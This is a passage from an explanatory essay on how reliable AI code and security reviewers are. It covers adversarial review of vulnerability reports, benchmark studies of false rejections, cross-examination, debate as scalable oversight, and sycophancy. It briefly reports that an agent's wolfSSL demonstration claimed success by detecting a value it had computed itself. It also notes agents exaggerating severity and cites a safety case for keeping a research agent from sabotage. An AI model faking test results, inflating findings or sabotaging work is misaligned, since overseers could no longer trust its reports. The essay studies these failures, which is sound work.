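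That leaves the lcms2 flaw, which Agarwal's reviewers had unanimously rejected.

### The real bug in lcms2

The lcms2 library converts colours between devices such as cameras and printers. Its `CubeSize()` function calculates the size of a colour table by multiplying the table's dimensions. If the result is too big to store as an ordinary integer, it wraps round to a much smaller number, a fault called an integer overflow. The program may then set aside too little memory for the table.

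The reviewers believed that an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes to exploit this and would have no plausible way to deliver one, so their verdict was "DO NOT FILE". Agarwal overrode them and had another agent search through combinations of dimensions. It found a 4.8-kilobyte file, about 36,000 times smaller, that triggered the overflow. The flaw is now CVE-2026-41254.

As with OpenSSL, the reviewers agreed because they shared an assumption that none of them had tested. An agent discovered the OpenSSL mistake by testing the finding, but the procedure does no further testing on candidates that reviewers reject. A mistaken rejection therefore stands unless the person in charge happens to doubt it.

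The first stage makes such mistakes more likely, because either opponent can reject a candidate alone. If each wrongly rejects 10% of real flaws and their errors are independent, 19% of real flaws will be rejected by at least one of them. Correlated errors would reduce that figure, but they would also make the wrong rejections look more convincing.

Agarwal acknowledges that the study doesn't measure recall, so nobody knows how many of the 135 rejected candidates were real. One proposed remedy, which Agarwal hasn't tested, is to have a fresh agent argue for any candidate the others have unanimously rejected. Running the procedure on old versions of programs with known vulnerabilities, and counting how many of those vulnerabilities it rejects, would also help.

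### Reviewing the C++ standard

Agarwal also used the procedure on the international standard for the C++ programming language. A defect in the standard might be a rule that contradicts another or doesn't express what the standards committee intended. Running a program can't settle whether such a defect is real. The closest thing to a test is the committee's decision to accept or reject the defect report.

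The agents proposed about 23 defects, and the procedure confirmed about 20, a much higher share than in the security work. But for each confirmed defect that affected what the language requires, there were about 19 that were only slips in wording. The committee accepted a fix for one substantive defect into its working draft, and the standard's editors merged five editorial changes.

As a partial substitute for a test, Agarwal sent 587 small programs to several C++ compilers and looked for disagreements. If one compiler accepts a program and another rejects it, either one of them is wrong or the standard is unclear. Someone still has to read the standard to decide which. The work led to three compiler bug reports.

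The procedure also caught four false defects. In one case, several agents from the same model family had confirmed a defect that was a deliberate choice by the committee. The choice was recorded only in a list of changes between two revisions of a proposal, so a reviewer could have studied the wording of the standard for a long time without learning this.

Agarwal thinks reviewing standards contributed to the OpenSSL failure. Reviewers of a standard have little to go on besides its text, so they have to reason from that. They approached OpenSSL the same way, although they could have compiled the code and run it. The ten reviewers analysed the padding at length before any agent ran the test that refuted them.

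### What a test run can't settle

Tests can be wrong too. An agent working on wolfSSL wrote a program to demonstrate that the library leaked a secret value. The program reported success, but it had detected a value that it had calculated itself. A test of `late_fee` would have the same problem if it multiplied 2 by −3 and reported the −6 without calling the function. Agarwal added a rule that a demonstration must measure the target's behaviour.

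A test that finds nothing also rules out only the cases it covers. The OpenSSL test disproved the claim the ten reviewers had endorsed, but the same part of the library contained a real padding oracle. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported it on 16 April 2026. As OpenSSL explains, the attacker writes a message with two encrypted keys, one that opens the message and one that is a probe. If the recipient's program doesn't specify which key to use, OpenSSL tries both.

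If the probe's padding is invalid, OpenSSL still has the good key and the message decrypts, but if the padding is valid, the wrong key inside the probe replaces the good one and decryption fails. The attacker can now tell whether the padding is valid. OpenSSL rated the flaw low severity because it knew of no application that would let a remote attacker do this.

Even a sound demonstration may not show that a flaw matters. In November 2026 Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with programs to reproduce them. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers' verdicts were:

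| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report had the issue backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Of the 45 reports, 91% identified real bugs and 11% identified real vulnerabilities, although curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. Running the code can show that a bug occurs, but someone still has to judge whether an attacker could do harm with it. Agarwal's agents also tended to exaggerate, and adversarial review lowered the severity score in eight of the nine cases Agarwal measured.

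The maintainers had to read all 45 reports and usually had to write the fixes themselves. Stenberg found the reports far too long. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. Stenberg wanted to know about real bugs, but was prepared to reconsider curl's participation if the scanner kept reporting such trivial ones.

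## How often AI reviewers reject correct code

When faults are rare, a reviewer's precision depends largely on its false-rejection rate. To measure that rate, researchers need programs they know are correct. They usually take these from public benchmarks, but some programs that the benchmarks label correct are wrong.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected 737 pairs of short Python programs from three benchmarks: 164 from HumanEval, 533 from MBPP and 40 from QuixBugs. Each pair has a correct and a faulty solution to the same written requirement. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the programs one at a time without running them. Each model used three prompts:

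- The direct prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no.
- The second prompt also asked for a short explanation.
- The full prompt asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

On average, the models rejected 41.9% of the correct programs with the direct prompt and 60.7% with the full one. The increase was smallest for Claude on MBPP, at 3.8 percentage points, and largest for GPT-4o on the same benchmark, where the rejection rate rose 52 points to 88%. The models also accepted fewer faulty programs, 7.9% instead of 11.5%, so the full prompt mainly made them stricter.

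Asking for a fix seems to matter more than asking for an explanation, at least for some models. Compared with its baseline, Mistral's model rejected fewer correct programs when it only had to explain its verdict, but more when it also had to propose a fix.

Jin and Chen also sorted the 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In nearly half, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, the model relied on requirements it had made up. GPT-4o sometimes rejected a program and then explained why it was correct.

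Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, had already tested a prompt that did not request a fix. They instructed the model to summarise the requirement, describe what the code did, and compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct HumanEval programs, up from 52%. However, the experiment covered only correct programs, so the prompt may also have made GPT-4o more likely to accept faulty ones.

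### A filter that tests the proposed fix

Jin and Chen proposed a filter that uses the reviewer's fix to check its verdict. Suppose a programmer has repaired `late_fee` so that it returns 0 for a book brought back early. A reviewer rejects the code, wrongly claiming that the fee can still be negative, and writes its own version. The filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the requirement. If both pass and always return the same fee, the filter reverses the rejection, because the fix changed nothing that the tests could detect.

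| Program under review | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the program |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the program |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Uses only the benchmark's tests and asks the reviewer again, up to twice |

The filter cut the average false rejection rate from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. False acceptance rose slightly for four of the five models, because weak tests can fail to distinguish a faulty program from its repaired version. The filter therefore works best for teams that already have good tests, though these teams also have the least need for a reviewer.

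### The same programs with newer models

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag reused the original programs, prompts and filter, and added Java versions of the HumanEval programs. The table gives the share of supposedly correct programs that each model rejected.

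| Models and labels | Direct prompt | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

For the audited row, Farrag removed programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests. For the adjudicated row, Farrag also compared disputed programs with their written requirements. Both rows include the Java programs.

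All six models rejected more correct programs with the full prompt, so Jin and Chen were right about the direction of the effect. On the audited programs, the full prompt raised the rejection rate for correct programs by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7). Farrag had decided beforehand that an increase of five points would justify switching prompts. The confidence interval extends below and above five, so the true increase may or may not be that large. With adjudicated labels, the increase was 2.2 points.

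Between the two studies, the proportional increase in false rejections changed much less than the increase in percentage points. In both, the full prompt raised false rejections to about 1.4 to 1.5 times the starting rate when scored on the original or audited labels, but the newer models started from a lower rate. Farrag also changed the sampling settings, the system prompt and how the models were accessed, so the difference may not be due to better models. There is some direct evidence that stronger models do better. With the full prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the audited correct programs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

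### Errors in the answer key

The MBPP tests that Jin and Chen released had a simple mistake. A similar test for `late_fee` would look like this:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(due, three_days_late) == 6
```

This defines a test called `check` but never runs it. The file also needs the line `check(late_fee)`. Without it, a version of `late_fee` that always returned 0 would pass.

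All 533 MBPP entries labelled correct passed these unused tests, as did 252 of the faulty ones. When Farrag called the tests, 507 of the entries labelled correct passed and none of the faulty ones did. The 533 entries also covered only 91 different requirements, so the same program appeared about six times on average. Eight of the programs labelled correct were wrong, and together they were counted 46 times.

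Other programs were wrongly labeled faulty. Farrag found 28 of these in MBPP that differed from an apparently correct program only in their indentation. The prompts told reviewers to ignore indentation errors, so a reviewer that followed the instructions and accepted one of these programs was marked wrong.

After the audit, 424 programs still had the label "correct". Farrag later found that 79 of them, or 19%, failed on valid inputs. One was supposed to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, it returned 6 instead of 7, but 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. The example in that requirement was also wrong, since it gave 4 for an input of 5, and 4! is 24, which isn't divisible by 5.

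Farrag found many of these faults by checking every audited "correct" program that at least one reviewer had rejected when using the full prompt. The check confirmed 39 new defects, 29 of which a reviewer had already named. The proposed fixes were often right too. In 64 cases, a fix and the "correct" program gave different outputs on an input that the requirement allowed. The requirement supported the fix in 57 of these cases and the original program in two.

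Whether all 79 programs should count as faulty is debatable. In 29 of them, the only fault appears at a numeric limit, for example when a number is too big for a Java integer. Someone setting a short exercise might not care about this. If those 29 count as correct, the false rejection rate is 5.0% with the direct prompt and 8.7% with the full one.

These errors also make the filter harder to judge. In Farrag's rerun, it reversed 62 of 195 rejections of audited "correct" Python programs, compared with more than half in the original study. But many of the 195 rejections were justified, and a good filter should not reverse those. It reversed 30 of the 58 rejections of programs in which Farrag confirmed no defect.

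Farrag looked for faults mainly in programs that reviewers had rejected, so faults in programs that every reviewer accepted could easily have been missed. Counting any such faulty programs as correct makes the adjudicated false-rejection rates look somewhat lower than they are and hides false acceptances.

The reviewers probably miss more faults of this kind than their scores on the benchmarks' faulty programs suggest. With the full prompt, they accepted only 0.8% of the programs with planted bugs. But they accepted the 79 defective "correct" programs about 40% of the time. Six reviewers gave about 474 verdicts on those programs, and about 285 were rejections (406 rejections that came with a fix, minus 121 on programs with no confirmed defect). The true acceptance rate for such faults is probably higher, because Farrag found most of the 79 by following up rejections.

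### Two more false alarms for nine repairs

Suppose a team submits 100 programs, 10 of them faulty. Farrag's adjudicated rates give these results:

| | Direct prompt | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Faulty programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Precision | 75% | 65% |
| Fixes that pass the tests | None requested | 9.2 |

The false alarms in the first row are 3.7% and 5.9% of the 90 correct programs. Both prompts catch nearly all the faulty programs. With the full prompt, reviewers correctly reject 9.9 programs, and 93.1% of the fixes they wrote for such programs passed the tests. The team therefore gets about 9.2 working repairs, along with two more false alarms than with the other prompt. With the audited labels, the increase is 4.9 false alarms.

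That trade-off is probably worthwhile for a developer who reads the review and tests the repair, but it is bad for an automated system that uses only the verdict, because the system gets the false alarms and ignores the fixes. A team might avoid the trade-off by first asking only for a verdict, then requesting an explanation and a fix if the reviewer rejects the code. Farrag suggests this but didn't test it.

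The figure of 9.2 repairs may be slightly high, because only 85.1% of fixes passed on the two strongest sets of tests, which would give 8.4. Farrag also reports that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug, as judged by other models. Those models correctly rejected all 30 explanations that Farrag had altered to blame the wrong line, but nobody compared their judgements with those of human reviewers. Jin and Chen's models named the right category of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, but this is a different task, because a reviewer can point to the faulty line without using the benchmark's name for the fault.

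Nobody timed developers with and without the explanations. The programs are also short functions that don't depend on other files, so fixes are easier to write and check than in a large pull request.

Fixes to correct programs were riskier. Of the 406 fixes that reviewers proposed for audited correct programs, 17.5% failed the tests or didn't run. Among the 121 fixes to programs with no confirmed defect, 28.9% did (confidence interval 14% to 44%). Applying such fixes automatically would cause regressions, as happened when Codex reviewed Claude's programs.

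In the example, automatic fixes would break about 1.5 correct programs (28.9% of 5.3) and repair 9.2 faulty ones. If only one program in 100 were faulty, they would break about 1.7 and repair 0.9. At these rates, automatic fixing breaks more programs than it repairs when over about 98% of the submitted programs are correct.

### Giving the reviewer test results

Farrag also ran each program on the examples printed in its requirement and showed the results to the reviewers. This lowered false rejection by 1.5 points on the audited labels. On the adjudicated labels the drop was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from no change. The examples probably helped so little because the reviewers' objections often involved inputs the examples didn't cover, such as negative numbers or very large ones.

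Better tests can make a much larger difference. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), six models reviewed 122 patches that GPT-5.4 had written for real Python projects. When the reviewers had organised but unchecked notes about each patch, they rejected between 19% and 75% of the acceptable patches. When they had results from the projects' official tests, four of the six rejected no acceptable patches, and two of those four judged all 122 patches correctly.

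Those official tests also determined which patches counted as acceptable, so the reviewers had access to the answer. Guo and colleagues call this an upper bound and also tried a version that a team could use on new code. A model wrote a test for each patch, and the system kept the test only if it failed on the old code. Unresolved cases went to a small reviewer model. This system still rejected 66% of the acceptable patches. Only 30% of the patches that passed the model's test were acceptable, barely above the 26% rate for all patches.

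Letting the reviewer run code doesn't guarantee useful evidence either. Farrag gave the HumanEval programs to OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, and allowed it to run Python. It caught all 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct, or 18%. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix.

### Twelve models reviewing hardware designs

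Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 models on code in Verilog, a language that engineers use to describe the circuits in a chip. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules, each with a correct and a faulty version, and simulations served as the oracle. Most of the faulty modules were real failures by models that had tried to write them. These are six of the 12 reviewers:

| Reviewer | Correct modules rejected | Faulty modules accepted |
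|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |

Eleven of the 12 reviewers accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they differed widely in how many correct ones they rejected. Some rejected correct modules by misapplying Verilog's rules, and others by inventing requirements about timing or resets. The rate at which a model rejects correct code also varies with the code and its correctness labels. Haiku rejected 2% of Mahmud's correct modules and 11% of Farrag's audited programs, even with the direct prompt.

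Planted bugs were easier to catch here too. On 42 designs that had both real and planted bugs, the models missed 5.6% of the real bugs and 1.8% of the planted ones, which were made by changing a single operator or value. A reviewer's score on planted bugs may therefore overstate how many real bugs it will find.

Mahmud also found errors in the answer key. Six of the original 120 pairs had a "faulty" module that failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Mahmud removed these pairs, which had accounted for half of all the apparent missed bugs. One "correct" module contradicts its specification and was rejected by all 12 models, but it stayed in the benchmark.

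Asking the same model again did little to reduce false rejections. When three models each reviewed every module five times, about 94% of the modules received the same verdict all five times, so a majority vote couldn't correct most of the mistakes.

Asking for the reason before the verdict helped some models much more. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict first, as Jin and Chen's prompts did. On one module, Google's Gemma 4 answered "correct" and then concluded in its explanation that the circuit was wrong. For three models that gave short answers, Mahmud tested the order separately from an instruction to trace the logic step by step. Tracing the logic after the verdict didn't help, but putting the reason first raised accuracy by about 8 points, and doing both raised it by 13.

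Some of that improvement came with more missed bugs. When the prompt asked for the reason first and included the tracing instruction, Gemma 4 rejected 18 correct modules instead of 44 and missed no more bugs than before. GPT-4.1 rejected 22 instead of 67, but it accepted 10 faulty modules instead of 2.

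## Cross-examination and debate between models

Some of the reviewers that rejected correct code had made up requirements. They might have avoided the mistake by asking the author what the program was for, but the experiments gave them no way to ask. Lawyers cross-examine witnesses for a different reason, to test whether their testimony is true. In 1904, the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth".

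### Witnesses who change their answers

Psychologists have tested Wigmore's claim, and it does not hold up well. *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) describes an experiment that Zajac and Hayne published in 2003. They took children aged five and six on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked the children what had happened and asked them four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of their interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether right or wrong. A child who remembered trying on handcuffs might hear that this never happened and that someone must have told them to say it.

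Under this pressure, 85% of the children changed at least one answer and a third changed all four. The children were as likely to change a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Their accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, even among those whose original answers had all been right. Children aged nine and ten did better but still changed 43% of their right answers.

The children probably hadn't forgotten the trip. In a later experiment that Zajac and colleagues describe, a different adult asked the original questions again a week after the cross-examination, and the children's accuracy returned to its earlier level. They seem to have been giving the answers the questioner wanted.

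Adults also change their testimony under cross-examination. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras (2011) showed people a video of a mock crime. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined them, knowing that changes to four points in their testimony would help the client. The witnesses changed both right and wrong answers, with 73% changing at least one of the four points, and accuracy fell by 26%.

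Cross-examination did better against deliberate lies. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, Fogliati and Bussey (2015) coached some children to lie about whether they had seen someone misbehave. These children told the truth more often when cross-examined than when asked the original questions again. But cross-examination also led uncoached children who had told the truth to retract it. An examiner who doesn't know whether a witness lied at first therefore can't tell whether the changed story is true.

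### One model questions another

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, turned cross-examination into a way of checking facts. One language model, the examinee, has made a claim. Another, the examiner, questions it and decides whether the claim is true. Neither can look anything up, and the two can be the same model with different instructions. The examination has three stages:

1. The examiner receives the claim and writes questions about it, which the examinee answers one at a time.
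2. The examiner reads the answers and can ask follow-up questions. This continues until it has no more questions or reaches a limit of five turns.
3. The examiner calls the claim correct or incorrect. If it does neither, the procedure counts the claim as rejected.

One examination tested the claim that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, and the examinee answered Hymenaeus. The examiner then asked whether Hera had any connection with marriage, and the examinee replied that she was the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. After a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, the examiner rejected the claim. The answers conflicted, although a more lenient examiner might have accepted the claim because Hera is a goddess of marriage.

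Cohen and colleagues tested the method on answers to 1,000 questions from each of four collections. ChatGPT examined each of its own answers three times, and the majority verdict counted. This caught 76% to 84% of the wrong answers, and 82% to 87% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Simply asking ChatGPT whether it was sure, instead of asking it specific questions, gave similar precision but caught only 18% to 36% of the wrong answers.

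Whether the follow-up questions helped is less clear. When GPT-3 examined its own answers to one dataset, the majority vote of three examinations with follow-ups scored an F1 of 78.0, a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, and a version without follow-ups scored 68.3. Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference between 78.0 and 68.3 to the follow-ups, but nearly all of it came from the majority vote unless the version without follow-ups also used three examinations.

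These results are now mostly of historical interest because the examinees were wrong so often. ChatGPT got 54% of its answers wrong on the hardest collection. The examiner's precision and recall imply that it rejected about 15% of the right answers. If an examinee were wrong only 5% of the time and the examiner kept the same error rates, only about 23% of the answers it rejected would actually be wrong.

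Few later methods build directly on LM vs LM. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still uses it as its example of cross-examination. Other methods compare different models instead of interrogating one of them, as in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) and *CHORD* (2026). Comparing models should help with errors that only one model makes, but different models often give the same wrong answer.

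### Errors that survive questioning

An examinee can be wrong without contradicting itself. In another of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the claim was that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. Asked how many vertices an octahedron has, the examinee said eight and added that three edges meet at each. Both are true of a cube, so an examiner could keep asking about vertices and edges and get consistent answers about the wrong shape.

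A common reason for failure was that the examinee also gave false answers during questioning. The researchers read 96 examinations and found such answers in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim. They suspect that the model had learned a set of wrong facts that agreed with one another.

More questions can't catch such errors. Let s be the share of wrong claims that the examinee defends consistently, and q the chance that one question exposes any other wrong claim. If the questions work independently, then after n of them

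share caught = (1 − s)(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

If s is 20% and q is 30%, seven questions, about the average number ChatGPT asked, would catch 73% of wrong claims. Fourteen would catch 79%, and no number of questions would catch more than 80%.

The same thing can happen with code. Suppose the author of `late_fee` wrongly believes that Python never gives a negative number of days. Under questioning, the author says that the fee can't be negative and that it is 0 for a book returned three days early. These answers agree, so the error shows up only when someone runs the function and gets −6.

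*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) studied how persistent such errors are, using 81 trivia questions that a small Qwen model had answered wrongly both at first and when asked to reconsider. Asking three more times corrected two answers. Starting a new chat corrected none, although an examiner might still have noticed a problem if the wrong answer changed. Telling the model the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%.

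Outside information repaired few errors unless it contained the answer. When Tran gave models a sentence retrieved from a reference text, they repaired 67% to 76% of persistent errors if the sentence contained the answer, and at most 16% if it didn't. Four models showed much the same pattern, though the largest had only 32 billion parameters. This is a reason for a reviewer to supply a test result or a passage from the specification instead of asking another question.

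### Debate before a judge

Another way to deal with a consistent story is to bring in an opponent who gains by exposing it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards each model for winning, so one model's gain is the other's loss. Once trained, a model can answer questions without a debate.

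The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose the judge can't read Python, and one debater falsely says that `late_fee` never returns a negative amount. As in code review, the opponent needs only one counterexample, such as a book returned three days early. The liar must then say what the function returns for that book, and the judge can check the answer with one subtraction. If the liar instead invents a bug in a correct function, the honest debater can ask for an input that triggers it.

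Debate is less reliable when the argument is long. A dishonest debater might present a hundred steps, one of them wrong, and the opponent might know the conclusion is false without being able to find the bad step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it emerged when people at OpenAI debated counterintuitive physics questions. It matters because the original proposal let the judge treat a failure to refute an argument as strong evidence that the argument was correct.

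The original theory also assumed that the honest debater had enormous computing power, because it might need to simulate an AI system for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, that could mean 50², or 2,500, steps instead of 2⁵⁰, which is about a quadrillion. The proofs apply to idealised debaters, so experiments are still needed to show how real ones behave.

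Most of the experiments have used reading comprehension. The debaters can read a story that the judge can't, and the judge has to choose between two answers to a question about it. In early versions with only one or two turns, debate didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let human debaters quote the story and let the judge ask questions. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% under "consultancy", in which a single expert argued for one answer that was wrong half the time.

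Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. For judges that were weaker models, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

The judges in these experiments could trust that quotations from the story were genuine, which judges of code reviews often can't do. They also had a lot to gain from the debates because they couldn't read the story themselves. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for an assigned answer. It also beat letting the judge answer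 alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results of that comparison were mixed on the other tasks.

Code review usually resembles those other tasks, because the judge can open the same files as the debaters. Debate might still help a judge who can open the code but doesn't understand it, though the evidence for that is much weaker.

More recently, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models are more persuasive when they argue for positions they believe. This helps the judge when the model's beliefs are true, but makes the judge's job harder when the model sincerely believes something false.

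*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to establish before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its work. The agent must have become good at debate, being good at debate must make it mostly honest, it must stay honest in use, and its job must tolerate some errors. The reading experiments bear mainly on the link between good debating and honesty, and only indirectly, since they measure whether judges pick the right answer.

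### Debate without a judge

Many systems described as debate have neither a judge nor opposing sides. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, three models answered a question, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers over two rounds. A majority vote then decided the group's answer, which the researchers compared with the result of a majority vote on the models' first answers.

| Group | Commonsense questions | Exam questions (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
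|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

The experiment tested ten groups on three kinds of question. Discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations, including all ten on commonsense questions. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the 12-point drop on exam questions is not. Mistral was the weakest of the three models, and three of the four groups that mixed it with one other model did worse on every kind of question.

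Models that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to drop a right answer when neither of the other models agreed with it. This is a poor way to use a group, since the dissenter is sometimes the only one who has noticed the mistake.

These results are more relevant to procedures that continue until everyone agrees, such as Qiu and Gill's, where the critic sometimes yielded to the reviewer. They don't refute the 2018 proposal, which gives each debater a reason to keep disagreeing and leaves the decision to someone else. The results also come from small models that are now old.

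### Right answers abandoned under challenge

A model can abandon a correct answer even when nobody gives it a reason to. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which cites studies from 2023 and 2024, asking "Are you sure?" led chat models to abandon between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording.

Such figures leave out the wrong answers that the same question repairs. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions, and Lee told each one that its answer didn't seem right and asked if it was sure. The model could write a reply before giving its final answer. Some replies had to stop after 96 tokens, while others could run to 1,024, which was usually enough for the model to finish its reasoning. These are four of the ten results:

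| Model, test and reply | Right at first | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, short | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, full | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science, full | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, school science, full | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

With longer replies, Qwen corrected many more wrong answers, though it also abandoned a few more right ones on MMLU. An evaluation that cuts replies short can therefore make a challenge look harmful when it would otherwise have helped.

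A challenge raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong, and the same is true of a review by Claude or Codex. On the science questions, OLMo corrected 36.8% of its wrong answers when challenged and changed 12.8% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, the break-even point is a starting accuracy of 36.8/(36.8 + 12.8), or 74.2%. OLMo started at 76.6% and its accuracy fell slightly, though the drop could be chance. A model that started at 95% with Qwen's rates from the second row would lose about 11 points.

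Lee's repair rates seem to contradict Tran, who found that asking again almost never fixed a wrong answer. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. On a question with four options, a model can work through them again, and if it rejects its wrong answer and picks another at random, it will be right a third of the time. A model that gives the wrong name for an open-ended trivia question has no such list to choose from. Also, asking again had already failed on all 81 of Tran's questions.

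A model's statements about its own mistakes can also be misleading. OLMo opened about 80% of its full replies on MMLU with a concession such as an apology, but it abandoned only 20% of its correct answers. A reviewer who treated each apology as an admission of error would record many faults that didn't exist.

Models are more likely to give in to a challenge that comes with an argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested somewhat newer models on exercises while giving them three kinds of misleading suggestions. Two kinds lowered relative performance by 7% and 11% on average. The third, a wrong solution written by another model, lowered it by 34%. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at the exercises but were highly vulnerable to being misled, while Gemini 3 Flash was affected least.

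A false finding from a good reviewer is much like that third suggestion, because its reasons sound right to another model. An author that has to respond to such a finding should at least be able to run the code.

### A mock court for code

Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Trial Begin*, applied the courtroom idea to security flaws. Their system, VulTrial, assigns language models four roles. A security researcher acts as prosecutor and lists possible vulnerabilities in a function. A "code author" acts as the defence and either refutes each charge or concedes it and proposes a remedy. A moderator summarises both sides, and a review board delivers the verdict. The system flags the function only if the board finds at least one charge valid, severe and in need of an immediate fix.

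The test set had 435 pairs of C and C++ functions. Each pair had one vulnerable function and one safe one, which shared at least 80% of their text. A pair counted as correct only if the system judged both functions correctly. With GPT-4o, a single agent got 9.2% of pairs right and VulTrial got 18.6%. Training the moderator on 50 extra pairs raised VulTrial's score to 22.1%.

Widyasari and colleagues describe the final figure as an improvement of 140% over the single agent, which is true but flattering. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right. The published results also allow us to work out how often each version flagged vulnerable and safe functions:

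| Version | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 19% | 17% | 9.2% |
| VulTrial, trained moderator | 57% | 47% | 22.1% |
| The same without the code author | 78% | 74% | 14.5% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 25% |

VulTrial's main effect was to make GPT-4o flag far more functions, both vulnerable and non-vulnerable. It also made the model slightly better at telling them apart, as the gap between the first two columns grew from about 3 points to 10. The code author, who defends the code, contributed to this improvement. Without that role, the board accepted most charges and the gap was only 5 points. Adding it cut false alarms by 26 points but also increased the share of vulnerable functions missed by 21 points.

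The moderator appears to matter even more, even though it only summarises. Removing it reportedly cut the share of correct pairs to 7.4%. However, all four published figures for the version without a moderator are identical to those for a version in which three of the agents had extra training, so one set may be a copying error.

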